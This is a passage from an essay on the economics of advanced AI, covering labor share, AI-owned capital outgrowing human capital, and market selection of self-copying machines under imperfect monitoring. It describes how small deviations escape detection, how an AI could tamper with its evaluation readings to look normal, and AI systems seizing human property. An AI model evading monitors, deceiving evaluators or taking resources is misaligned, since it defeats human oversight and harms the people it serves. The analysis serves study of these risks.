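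Trammell's historical evidence isn't decisive either, because past inventions competed with human-made goods mostly on function. He also concedes that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than computers, even though computers play far better.

Brian Albrecht (2026) observes in *You are not a horse* that demand for human work can reach zero only if no spending pays for human work at any point in a supply chain. He supposes that AI does all the work in 85% of the economy and that at least 30% of the remaining spending pays for human work. The labor share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. This is a reasonable argument against predicting zero, but Trammell had already said that a share below 5% would concentrate influence about as much as zero would. In the first section's example, human-serving agents spread faster only if *q* was above 20%. Wages of 4.5% would leave *q* far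 below that without income from capital, and a few famous performers might earn most of those wages.

### Would production collapse without workers to buy things?

Some writers think automation would defeat itself, because the workers it replaces are also the customers. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

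Imas turns this into a model in which output equals

*Y* = *a* / (1 − *m*)

where *a* is what households buy regardless of their income and *m* is the average fraction of each extra dollar that they spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. With a labor share of 60%, *m* is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62, and with *a* at 38, output is 100. Then AI cuts the labor share to 5%, and *m* falls to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so *a* rises only to 40. Output drops to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

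The model seems much too sensitive to changes in the labor share. With *a* at 40, output falls below 100 once the labor share drops below 57%, only three points under its starting value. The actual US labor share has fallen by more than three points since the start of the century, and output has kept growing.

This version leaves out investment, so the money that owners don't spend disappears. Normally, their savings would push interest rates down until firms borrowed the money to build things. Imas therefore adds investment and finds that output can still collapse if interest rates can't fall far enough. In his example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a collapse, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable opportunities.

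But owners may have reason to invest even without consumers. Trammell notes that rich people already compete for status by owning impressive companies, or just by having the most wealth. Once machines can build machines, two people competing over who owns more could in principle keep investment going indefinitely.

Owners may also find new things to want. Imas gives air conditioning, international travel and video games as past examples, and suggests AI companions and life extension as future ones. He concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because governments would step in first, but that weak demand could slow growth.

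Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which the economy declines because people save too little, rather than because they spend too little, as on the island. In their model, young people save part of their wages, which pays for the next generation's machines and buildings. As software becomes more durable, firms need fewer programmers to write new code, so wages fall and young people save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, with 65% less physical capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

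### Who would the machines produce for?

A collapse like the one on the island would be terrible for the workers, but *q* would stay at 1. The ten owners would be the only buyers left, and an AI system that failed to please them would earn nothing. They would also be the only buyers if they found new wants, but AI developers would then compete for a large market instead of a small one. Either way, AI would adapt to the tastes of a few people.

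Investment for its own sake is more troubling. When an owner pays AI agents to make her fortune grow as fast as possible, a person has chosen the goal, so *q* is still 1. But her money rewards the agents that are best at accumulating hardware and capital. Suppose this spending pays the two types of agent in the first section's example 0.95 and 1.05, as non-human spending did. If more than 80% of human spending were of this kind, the expansion-oriented agent would spread faster even though every dollar came from a person.

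On the island, production collapses partly because machines never buy anything. If AI systems owned some of the machines, they could spend the revenue on more machines, and production could continue even if neither the workers nor the human owners bought anything. *q* would then fall. In a collapse, firms would lose sales, which would give them a reason to want people to have money again. If AI buyers replaced the lost customers, firms could do well while most people had nothing to spend.

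## Could capital owned by AI outgrow capital owned by people?

AI systems could replace lost human customers only if they had their own money, and today they own essentially nothing. The economist Anton Korinek has studied whether an economy could run without human customers.

### An economy that doesn't need people

Economists usually treat people as agents and machines as objects. They count a worker's lunch as consumption, the purpose of the whole system, and a robot's spare parts as investment, which matters only because it helps to make something for people later. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction. In his framework, humans and machines both absorb spending, which maintains, improves or multiplies them, and both supply services in return. Total output is

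*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

where *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the work that humans and machines do, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivity, and *T* is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Humans and machines together absorb all the output, and how much each group absorbs determines how fast it grows.

Suppose that machines can do every kind of work, including mining and chip-making. Each machine produces 1.3 units of output a year, uses 1 unit for power and repairs, and takes 1 unit to build. A hundred machines then have 30 units left over and can become 130 machines within a year, without any person buying anything. They stop multiplying only when land or energy becomes so scarce that each machine produces just enough to maintain itself. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. The machines wouldn't have to be conscious,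 since computer viruses already absorb resources without consciousness.

This shows that such an economy is feasible, not that it is likely. In the framework, unproductive machines compete with people for resources, so more machines means fewer people. If machines are productive enough, more of them can support more people, at least up to a point. How much each group gets depends on what it controls. AI systems could hold property because they start with some, are more productive or save more patiently. They could also ignore property rights and take resources by cunning or force.

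### Two economies side by side

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual" economy in which AI systems control their own earnings. Managers might grant them this control to keep up with competitors, or the systems might seize it. They could hold property through legal rights, human front men or illegal schemes. If they respect human property, both people and AI accumulate capital, but human work becomes a negligible part of production and AI's share of capital tends toward 100%. Economic growth speeds up, and all the gains from the acceleration go to AI.

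This outcome depends on the human economy being nearly stagnant. In this scenario, people manage their capital themselves, helped at most by AI tools. If they could hire equally capable AI, or lend their capital to the AI economy, they might earn similar returns and keep their share.

The same framework implies that to stay rich, an AI system would have to buy physical capital, such as chips and robots, while its work still paid well. Once AI can do all cognitive work, software becomes plentiful and physical capital becomes the scarce input. Software's share of income may rise sharply at first but eventually falls toward zero, while physical capital's share rises toward 100%. An AI system that owned only itself would therefore end up with almost none of the economy's income.

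### How a small share could grow

AI systems might acquire their first capital even if people began by owning everything. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that investors can't predict exactly how much a new venture will earn, so they can't set terms that leave nothing for whoever runs it. If people lose 1% of their share in each round of growth and get none of it back, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99^*n*, which is about half after 69 rounds and about 1% after 458.

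According to the essay, much larger leaks are likely, because people who own the old kinds of capital usually miss much of the growth in new ones. When the Industrial Revolution began, for example, the landed aristocracy controlled politics and most capital. Within 100 to 200 years it was a minor force, largely because the new wealth came from factories and railways, whose founders often started small and reinvested their profits.

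But wealth can also leak back to people, since AIs that own capital might pay them rent, fees and taxes. If people lose 3% of their share each round and gain 1% of the AI share, they end up with 25% of the wealth instead of nothing. The split then stops changing, because 3% of people's quarter equals 1% of the AIs' three-quarters.

Even if AI systems start with a small share of wealth, they can come to own most of it if their wealth keeps growing faster than people's. The ratio of AI-owned to human-owned wealth grows at the difference between their growth rates. If AI systems own 1% of all wealth, the ratio is 1 to 99, so it must grow 99-fold before they own half. With continuous growth, this takes ln(99) divided by the difference in growth rates, or about 92 years if AI-owned wealth grows five percentage points a year faster. The table gives the time to reach half from other starting shares.

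| AI share at the start | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 921 years | 184 years | 46 years |
| 1% | 460 years | 92 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 220 years | 44 years | 11 years |

Starting with a hundredth as much wealth only doubles the time, so keeping the initial AI share tiny delays the result without preventing it.

Capital owned by AI could outgrow capital owned by people even if both earn the same return, because wealth grows at the rate of return minus the rate at which its owner spends it. If everyone earns 8% a year, and people spend 5% of their wealth each year while AI owners reinvest everything, human wealth grows 3% a year and AI wealth grows 8%. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so that shares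 of wealth stay roughly fixed. That would also require people and AI owners to spend similar fractions of their wealth.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general result about which owners keep their wealth. If markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a contract on every possible event, an owner's long-run survival depends only on her patience and the accuracy of her beliefs. A discount factor *β* measures patience. Someone with a *β* of 0.96 cares 96% as much about next year's satisfaction as about this year's.

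In Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, the survival index is

*s* = log *β* − Σ *p* log(*p*/*b*)

where *p* is the true probability of each possible event and *b* is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. If her index is lower than another trader's, her consumption eventually shrinks toward nothing.

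For example, suppose that either event A or event B happens each year, with equal probability. One trader knows this, but the other thinks A has a 60% chance, and both split their savings between bets on A and B in proportion to their beliefs. The mistaken trader's wealth relative to her rival's rises by 20% when A happens and falls by 20% when B happens. After one of each, her relative wealth is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it was, so she loses 4% relative to her rival every two years on average.

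A trader with mistaken beliefs can make up for her losses by saving more. In the simplest version of the model, each trader saves a fraction *β* of her wealth every year. If the mistaken trader has a *β* of 0.99 and her rival has 0.96, her extra saving gains her about 6% on her rival every two years, which more than covers the 4% loss from her mistaken beliefs. If both had accurate beliefs, the one who saves more would go from 1% of their combined wealth to half in about 149 years.

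These results assume that the economy doesn't grow without limit. If it does, the outcome also depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying. Blume and Easley's index then becomes *s* + *δg*, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is higher for an owner whose satisfaction fades more slowly. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, because extra consumption will add little to their satisfaction by then. An AI system that wants as many copies of itself as possible may never reach that point. Suppose *δ* is 0.5 for the AI system and −1 for people, and the economy grows by 10% a year. Their indices then differ by 0.15 even if they are equally patient and well informed, which is about five times the gap produced by discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96. Fast growth could therefore strongly favour AI owners.

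The theorem can fail when markets are incomplete, because a well-informed trader may have no way to bet against a mistaken one. In Blume and Easley's example, two traders start with equal wealth and can save only by buying the same asset. One correctly believes that it will double her money, while the other thinks that it will triple his, so he saves more. By the tenth period she has only 2.5% of their combined wealth, even though she saved the amount that was best for her.

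Real markets are very incomplete. Ordinary investors can't buy shares in most start-ups, and nobody can buy a reliable contract that pays out if AI systems acquire most of the world's wealth. So the theorem doesn't prove that patient, well-informed AI owners would displace people. Missing markets could even protect people. In the model, impatient traders can lose everything because complete markets let them sell all their future income in advance. If the law or a lack of lenders prevented those sales, they would still receive their income each year.

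### Which owners would inherit the earth?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, applies similar reasoning to rich and poor people. It argues that inequality from saving used to correct itself. When rich people accumulated capital, extra tools were less useful without extra workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers stay useful as they multiply, which removes this correction. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up belonging to the people who start out richest, save most, can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and take the right amount of risk.

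The right amount of risk here is roughly what the Kelly rule recommends, which is the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. Lo and Zhao use the same measure for fitness. A much more cautious investor's wealth grows too slowly, and a much bolder investor eventually loses too much. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

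AI systems could satisfy most of these conditions. They could save indefinitely and follow the Kelly rule exactly, and Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than a person. The systems would lack only a large starting fortune, which would delay their capital from outgrowing people's but not necessarily prevent it.

Trammell and Patel nevertheless expect human heirs to own the capital. New fortunes now go partly to founders who weren't rich before. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to disappear when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, because people will own those systems. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that AI founders can build up capital of their own. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI system that starts a company can keep a founder's stake.

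Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel take human ownership for granted. He expects AI systems to end up with all property if they can own any, and to find it very difficult to operate and transact if they can't. That difficulty seems smaller than he suggests, since agents already trade with their principals' money.

Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that property rights might not survive. Societies have often taken property from groups that were rich but had little power, and AI systems could take human property while respecting each other's. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to waving an ownership claim written in crayon at the sea. If Yudkowsky is right, the growth arithmetic is too optimistic, because it assumes that people lose wealth only through slower growth.

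### Could AI save on people's behalf?

Loyal AI systems might be able to outcompete AI owners on people's behalf. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes work from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parent's care for her children directs it. Similarly, an AI steward could earn and invest money for a person who decides what the money is ultimately for.

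Carlsmith discusses what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that an AI system working for people could do anything to gain resources and influence that an AI system with other goals could do. If this is true, people who start with 99% of the wealth should be able to keep about that share.

People might keep most of the wealth without living frugally. Suppose that people own 99 units of wealth, AI systems own 1, everyone earns 20% a year, and AI systems spend nothing. If people spend 5% of their wealth every year, AI systems will own half of the total in about 92 years. People could instead spend 5 units in the first year and increase their spending by 5% a year, doubling it every 14 years. About 5/(0.20 − 0.05), or 33, of their original units would pay for all of this spending. The other 66 would grow as fast as the AI systems' single unit,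 so the human share would never fall below 98.5%.

Even if people kept ownership in this way, AI might not stay useful to them. Their spending on themselves would fall from about a quarter of their income to less than half a percent within 30 years. Stewards would invest the rest, and if they copied their rivals' strategies, their investments would favor expansion-oriented agents even with *q* near 1, as happens when owners invest only to grow richer. People could tell their stewards to invest only in companies that served them. If this lowered their returns by one percentage point a year, AI owners starting with 1% of capital would need about 460 years to reach half, so people could keep this restriction for a long time.

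Carlsmith gives several other reasons why the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. A good steward might refuse to lie or steal. It would have to protect fragile human bodies, and it might use resources to make sure that its successors kept its values, while a less careful rival put those resources into growth. People also have to choose their stewards well, and many already choose assistants that flatter them.

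The hardest case, for Carlsmith, is a "locust-like" agent that values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Two ordinary rivals in an arms race would both prefer to spend less on weapons, so both could gain from an agreement. A locust-like agent might not want an agreement, because it values the race itself. It would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A steward that wanted to use the galaxy for people could not copy this strategy without destroying the galaxy. How much this matters depends on whether burning more resources really makes expansion faster and whether territory is easier to defend than to seize, and both are unknown.

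### A small share of a huge economy

Losing most of the wealth wouldn't necessarily make people poor. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept 1% of it, they could buy ten times as much as today's entire economy produces, as long as the prices of the things they wanted didn't rise. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. After that wealth had doubled 16 times, the gift could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth.

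Mowshowitz would happily accept a future in which he had a thousand times his present wealth and others owned galaxies, as long as he could enjoy what he had in peace. That condition matters because large owners can turn wealth into political power. But if we consider only living standards, he seems right to care more about how much people have than about their share of the total.

The calculation about the billionaires measures wealth by how much it can buy of what people need. Korinek points out that the goods people consume depend more on human work than the goods machines use, so the goods machines use should get cheaper faster. If computing power becomes a million times cheaper while homes only halve in price, the economy may seem to grow enormously while people become much less rich than the figures suggest.

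To influence which AI systems spread, people also need a large share of total spending, not just a large amount. In the first section's example, human-serving agents lost ground to their rivals whenever *q* was below 20%, however big the economy was. But these agents might not have to compete with their rivals for every sale. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the amount of drug research depended on patients' total income, not on their share of the world's income. Similarly, a few trillion dollars of human spending could support many AI developers even if AI buyers spent a thousand times more elsewhere.

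Human-serving agents could therefore persist in a niche. If they sold only to people, and people bought only from them, they would earn 1.2 per round in the first section's example, regardless of what AI buyers did. Since they need only 1 to keep their copies running, they could multiply until people's spending could support no more of them. They might become a tiny fraction of all AI agents and still serve everyone. But people would have to be able to recognise them, or expansion-oriented agents would enter the niche too.

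### Competing for land and energy

Agents in a niche still need electricity, chips and somewhere to run. Suppose electricity makes up half of the human-serving agent's running costs. If buyers outside the niche push the price of electricity up by 50%, those costs rise from 1 to 1.25, which is more than the 1.2 the agent earns. The agent then starts to disappear, even though its human customers are as loyal as before and spend just as much.

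Korinek thinks the main danger to people is the scarcity of things that nobody can make more of. If the number of machines grows until there is no spare energy or land, people must outbid them for what they need to live. Korinek calls this a Malthusian race, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought that population tends to outgrow its food supply. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, adds that artificially enhanced humans, as well as machines, could take a growing share of these resources.

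Scarcity could help people instead if they owned the scarce things. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now earn about 5% of the world's income, but they think that share could approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. Suppose people own 90% of natural resources and only 1% of everything else that earns income. They would get about 5.5% of all income when resources earn 5% of it, and 45.5% when resources earn half, because AIs that own other capital would have to pay them for land and energy.

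The aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution also owned land, but their position weakened because factories could produce far more per acre than farms. Landowners are in a stronger position when an economy has no room left to expand. People would benefit only if they kept their land, though, and most own little. Korinek suggests that one way to protect people's access to land is a "human reservation", in which they receive restricted property rights.

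As rents grew, AI owners would also have more reason to stop paying them. Growiec and colleagues warn that the human and AI economies could conflict over Earth's limited energy, land or minerals unless the AI economy moved into space. In their worst scenario, AI systems ignore human property rights, take all the physical capital and decide how much income people receive, if any.

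## Can market prices contain AI that favours its own expansion?

People could stop benefiting from the economy even if AI systems never owned anything. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether market prices alone would keep machines useful in an economy where people own every firm and all the electricity, and can unplug any machine.

### Machines that make machines

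In the model, machines use electricity to produce either consumption goods for people or new machines. The supply of electricity is fixed, and machines have to be replaced every round.

Suppose people own 100 units of electricity, and a machine with *e* units makes 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output each round. People do best with 100 machines. Each machine then gets one unit of electricity and makes two units of output. One unit replaces the machine and the other goes to people, so people get 100 consumption goods a round. They would get 83 with 50 machines and 90 with 150.

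A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market while firms maximise their profits. New firms enter whenever they can make a profit, which drives profits to zero. In the example, a machine, a consumption good and a unit of electricity each cost 1. A firm spends 2 on a machine and its electricity, then sells two units of output for 2. The owners of the electricity earn 100 and buy the 100 consumption goods.

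Each machine's software turns the first *h* units of output into copies of the machine, which carry the same software, and the rest into consumption goods. The best value of *h* for people is 1. A machine with an *h* of 1.1 makes 1.1 copies on average and only 0.9 consumption goods. People choose how much electricity each machine gets, but they can't rewrite its software. Copying errors occasionally produce a machine with a different *h*.

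An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no such variant can multiply faster than the normal machines while it is still too rare to affect prices. An unstable equilibrium won't last, because an error will eventually produce a variant that spreads.

### If buyers can see the software

Theorem 1 shows that if buyers can see the exact software in every machine, an equilibrium exists that is both stable and best for people.

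In this equilibrium, any machine with an *h* above 1 has a price of zero. Suppose a firm has a machine with an *h* of 1.1. Running it on a unit of electricity costs 1 and yields 0.9 consumption goods and some worthless copies of the machine. The firm would lose money, so it leaves the machine unplugged, and the variant dies out.

But the theorem shows only that such prices are possible. If buyers paid 1 for every kind of machine, the same firm would break even, and the variant would grow by 10% a round even though every buyer could see what it was doing. A machine that favours copying is worth whatever other people will pay for the copies, like an asset in a bubble. So transparency makes market discipline possible but doesn't guarantee it, because buyers also have to expect each other to refuse these machines.

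### If buyers can't see it

If nobody can tell machines apart, they all sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Theorem 2 shows that any variant with an *h* above 1 then spreads, and that in the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines. In the example, this equilibrium has 300 machines, and each gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one copy. People get no consumption goods.

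At this point people still own every firm, every machine and all the electricity. But the electricity is worthless to them, because no machine will turn it into anything they want, however much electricity they supply. In the previous section, owning land and energy could protect people because AI owners would have to pay for those resources, but here nobody pays. AI systems have no money of their own, so AI spending hasn't lowered *q*. Targeting failed because buyers rewarded machines that didn't help people.

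Hadfield and Koh call this a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem", the standard result that competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, points out that humans "remain in charge" in Ely and Szentes's model, and studies agents that are not under human control and have to police one another.

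### Why small deviations escape

Most real buyers know something about what they are buying. In the third version of the model, buyers see a reading, with random error, of how many copies a machine made, and the price of those copies can depend on the reading. Ely and Szentes's main result, Theorem 3, is that even if the reading is very precise, as long as it is imperfect, the only stable equilibrium is again the one with no consumption.

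Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 in either direction. A normal machine makes one copy, so its readings fall between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers have no reason to pay less for copies with any reading in this range, because normal machines produce all of these readings. Readings above 1.1 do reveal a variant. Ely and Szentes consider the harshest possible response, in which buyers destroy every copy with such a reading. Even then, a variant multiplies each round by at least

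*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *a* is the largest possible error, 0.1 here, and *G* gives the probability that the error is small enough for the reading to pass. For a normal machine, the product is exactly 1.

Equation 9 in the paper shows how this product changes as *h* rises:

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

The first term is the gain from making more copies. The second is the loss from a higher risk of detection, where *g* measures how common errors of a given size are. When *h* is barely above 1, only an error close to the maximum would push the reading over the limit. Ely and Szentes assume that the frequency of errors falls to zero as their size approaches the maximum, so the second term is close to zero while the first is close to 1. A slightly greedier machine therefore always spreads.

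For example, suppose errors are most common near zero and become steadily rarer up to 0.1. A variant that makes 1 + *e* copies gains *e* and has a 50*e*² chance of a reading above the limit. When *e* is 0.1, the gain of 0.1 is much smaller than the penalty of 0.5. When *e* is 0.01, the gain of 0.01 is twice the penalty of 0.005.

| Extra copies (*e*) | Chance of a reading above 1.1 | Surviving copies per machine |
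|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

The gain is proportional to *e* but the penalty is proportional to *e*², so the gain is always larger when *e* is small enough. Better monitoring lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it. If the error never exceeded 0.01, the penalty would be 5,000*e*². A variant that made 1.01 copies would lose half of them, but one that made 1.0001 copies would still spread.

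### How long would it take?

Theorem 3 doesn't specify the speed, which in the example depends heavily on how good the monitoring is. With errors of up to 0.1, the most successful variant makes about 1.01 copies and gains roughly 0.5% a round on normal machines. If one machine in a million starts out as this variant, it takes about 2,800 rounds to become half of all machines. With errors of up to 0.01, it takes about 276,000 rounds, because making the readings ten times as precise slows the best variant a hundredfold. If a round lasted a day, the first case would take less than 8 years and the second about 750. People who kept improving their monitoring could delay the outcome for a very long time, but they would never make the efficient equilibrium stable.

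Even then, the typical machine would be only 1% worse than before. Ely and Szentes compare equilibria without tracing the path between them, but the example suggests what might happen next. If people scrapped the surplus machines each round, they would lose about 1% of their consumption. If they kept every machine running on an equal share of the electricity, the number of machines would nearly triple in about 110 rounds, and all the output would go into replacing them.

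Scrapping the surplus wouldn't be enough by itself. Once most machines made 1.01 copies, buyers would consider readings of up to 1.11 normal. A variant that made 1.02 copies could then spread in the same way, and nothing in the market would stop further small increases.

### Do real errors fit the theorem?

The claim that any imperfection leads to zero consumption is too strong, because the result depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a variant that deviates by *e* would have a 5*e* chance of a reading above the limit. The penalty would be five times the gain, however small the deviation, and the efficient equilibrium would survive. But large measurement errors are usually rarer than small ones, so Ely and Szentes's assumption is more realistic.

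The variants also have to differ only slightly in *h*. If copying errors never changed *h* by less than 0.02, monitoring with errors of up to 0.1 would contain every variant. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects AI evolution to take much larger steps, because AI systems that design their successors can change almost everything at once.

Large changes should be easier to notice, unless an AI system can influence how people evaluate it. In the example, errors in the readings are unrelated to the machine's software. Suppose instead that a machine made 1.1 copies and its software lowered the reading by 0.1. It would look normal, and its copies would double in number relative to normal machines in just over seven rounds.

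In Harris's more general model of this danger, people decide how much computing power each program gets, and the programs design their successors. Later programs aren't guaranteed to be fitter, but the population approaches the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of leaving a copy that then copies itself unchanged forever. If people reward both real capability and successful deception, and the two evolve independently, the programs end up with as much of each as they can reach. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still learn to cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

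### Selection in simulated markets

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment that resembles the version of the model in which buyers can't see the software. They gave populations of 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem each round for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose prompt was a reworded version of a profitable agent's.

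Every agent received 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other had no fine for wrong answers and charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. An agent that worked through the problem in 300 tokens lost 200 units a round, so agents that answered without working survived longer. Prompts that evolved in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory," and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

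When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. The change wasn't statistically significant, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they couldn't have been scheming. The experiment confirms that selection can quickly ruin a quality that buyers don't pay for, at least when prompts pass from one agent to the next. It doesn't test Theorem 3, because the second market didn't reward accuracy, whereas Ely and Szentes's buyers can see almost everything.

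*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models something closer to imperfect monitoring. In its simulations, each AI model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models with high scores get copied more. When scores and true values were unrelated, about 35% of the surviving beliefs were harmful ones that scored well. This share fell steadily as the test improved and reached zero only when the test was perfect. In a version with mutation, harmful beliefs became significantly rarer without a loss in test scores only when evaluators got better and also kept updating the test.

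Imperfect tests did partial damage in Eicher's simulations but eliminate all consumption in Ely and Szentes's model. This is probably because a harmful belief in Eicher's simulations gained nothing from being harmful and spread only if it happened to score well. In Ely and Szentes's model, each unit of output that a machine withholds from people becomes another copy of the machine, so machines that withhold more always have an advantage. How far Theorem 3 applies to real AI therefore depends on how directly an AI system can turn what it withholds from people into its own growth.

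### What would rescue human consumption?

Buyers in the model fail partly because their idea of a normal machine shifts as the machines change. Suppose an inspector destroyed every copy with a reading above 1.1, whatever the typical machine was like, and people scrapped any surplus. In the example, the drift would stop at about 1.01 copies per machine, because beyond that the risk of detection grows faster than the gain. People would lose about 1% of their consumption instead of all of it.

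A slightly stricter limit would prevent even that loss. If the inspector destroyed copies with readings above 1.09, normal machines would lose 0.5% of their copies, and machines that made 1.01 copies would lose 2%. The extra 1.5 points lost by the faster-copying machines is more than the 1% they gain from making more copies.

A buyer acting alone wouldn't enforce this limit, because a reading of 1.095 almost always comes from a normal machine and she would be turning down a good purchase. Everyone benefits if all buyers refuse machines with such readings, but each buyer does slightly better by accepting them, so a law or an industry rule would have to set the limit. Theorem 3 shows that prices set by profit-seeking buyers can't contain machines that favour their own expansion, but it leaves open whether people could contain them by enforcing a limit together.

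In the earlier dispute about domestication, Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI as long as foresighted people do the selecting. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that people domesticated animals by their visible traits for millennia without understanding genetics. A breeder who keeps the same idea of a good dog for decades does the same job as the inspector. People also do all the selecting in Ely and Szentes's market, but none of them has a reason to keep to the original standard.

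Buyers in the model see one reading at a time, but an inspector could also combine readings from a variant's descendants, which all share its software. If someone recorded which machine made which, the average of 1,000 readings from one family would typically be off by only about 0.001 in the example, so a machine that made 1.01 copies would stand out. A smaller deviation would take more readings to detect, but a family that spreads also supplies more readings. This would work only if the machines couldn't tamper with the readings or the family records.

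People could stop deviations from accumulating by reinstalling the original software. If they did so every 100 rounds, a variant that started as one machine in a million would never exceed two in a million. AI developers already do something similar when they make every copy of a model from one master version. This protection would weaken if AI systems prepared the next master version, because an error in it would reach every copy.

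Marginal Revolution's blog post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) responded to an earlier draft of the paper with other suggestions. One was to let costs rise as machines multiply. That seems unlikely to save consumption, because the fixed electricity supply already limits the number of machines, and a cost that affects all machines equally wouldn't stop one type from outpacing another. Another suggestion was to use better contracts instead of simply destroying any detected variant. The machines in the model follow their software and wouldn't respond to payment, but the firms that run them might. A firm that was liable for surplus copies later traced to it by an audit would have a reason to count and scrap them before selling.

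Only some AI deployments would need these controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment", with measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become capable enough of evolving to need them. Any controls that people introduced would have to stay in place. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds, in a different model, that once people lift restrictions on deployment, selection again favours whatever spreads fastest.

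## Does dependence on humans favour AI that helps them?

The machines in Ely and Szentes's model couldn't run without people's electricity, but selection still drove them to give people nothing in return. This counts against an argument Samuel Butler made in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Butler predicted that machines would one day be superior to people, but thought "the machines will treat us kindly", much as people treat their horses and dogs, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them.

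Butler observed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped plants and animals. But he thought machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and he ended the letter by urging people to destroy every machine immediately.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Lo and Zhao, turns Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model. In the model, dependence on humans isn't enough by itself to favour AI that helps them. Suppose one company's AI agents improve public health, and the healthier population builds more data centres. Rival agents that did nothing for public health can use those data centres too. Only the helpful agents used resources to improve health, but their rivals share the benefit, so the rivals outcompete them. Helping spreads only if people reward the agents that helped and not the rest.

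### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao argue that people could favour helpful AI agents when AI systems break down. In their model, a lineage is a group of agents that inherit the same policy, such as the copies of one model family. Agents in a lineage often share weights, software and data centres, so a bad update or a power shortage could stop them all at once. If people then restore mainly the agents that have helped them, helping works like insurance. An agent gives up some growth in normal times in return for support when it most needs it.

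The model extends the one in Brennan and Lo's *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012), in which individuals choose between two actions. In Lo and Zhao's version, each agent in each round either helps people or puts everything into making copies. Agents in a lineage inherit the same probability of helping, but each chooses independently.

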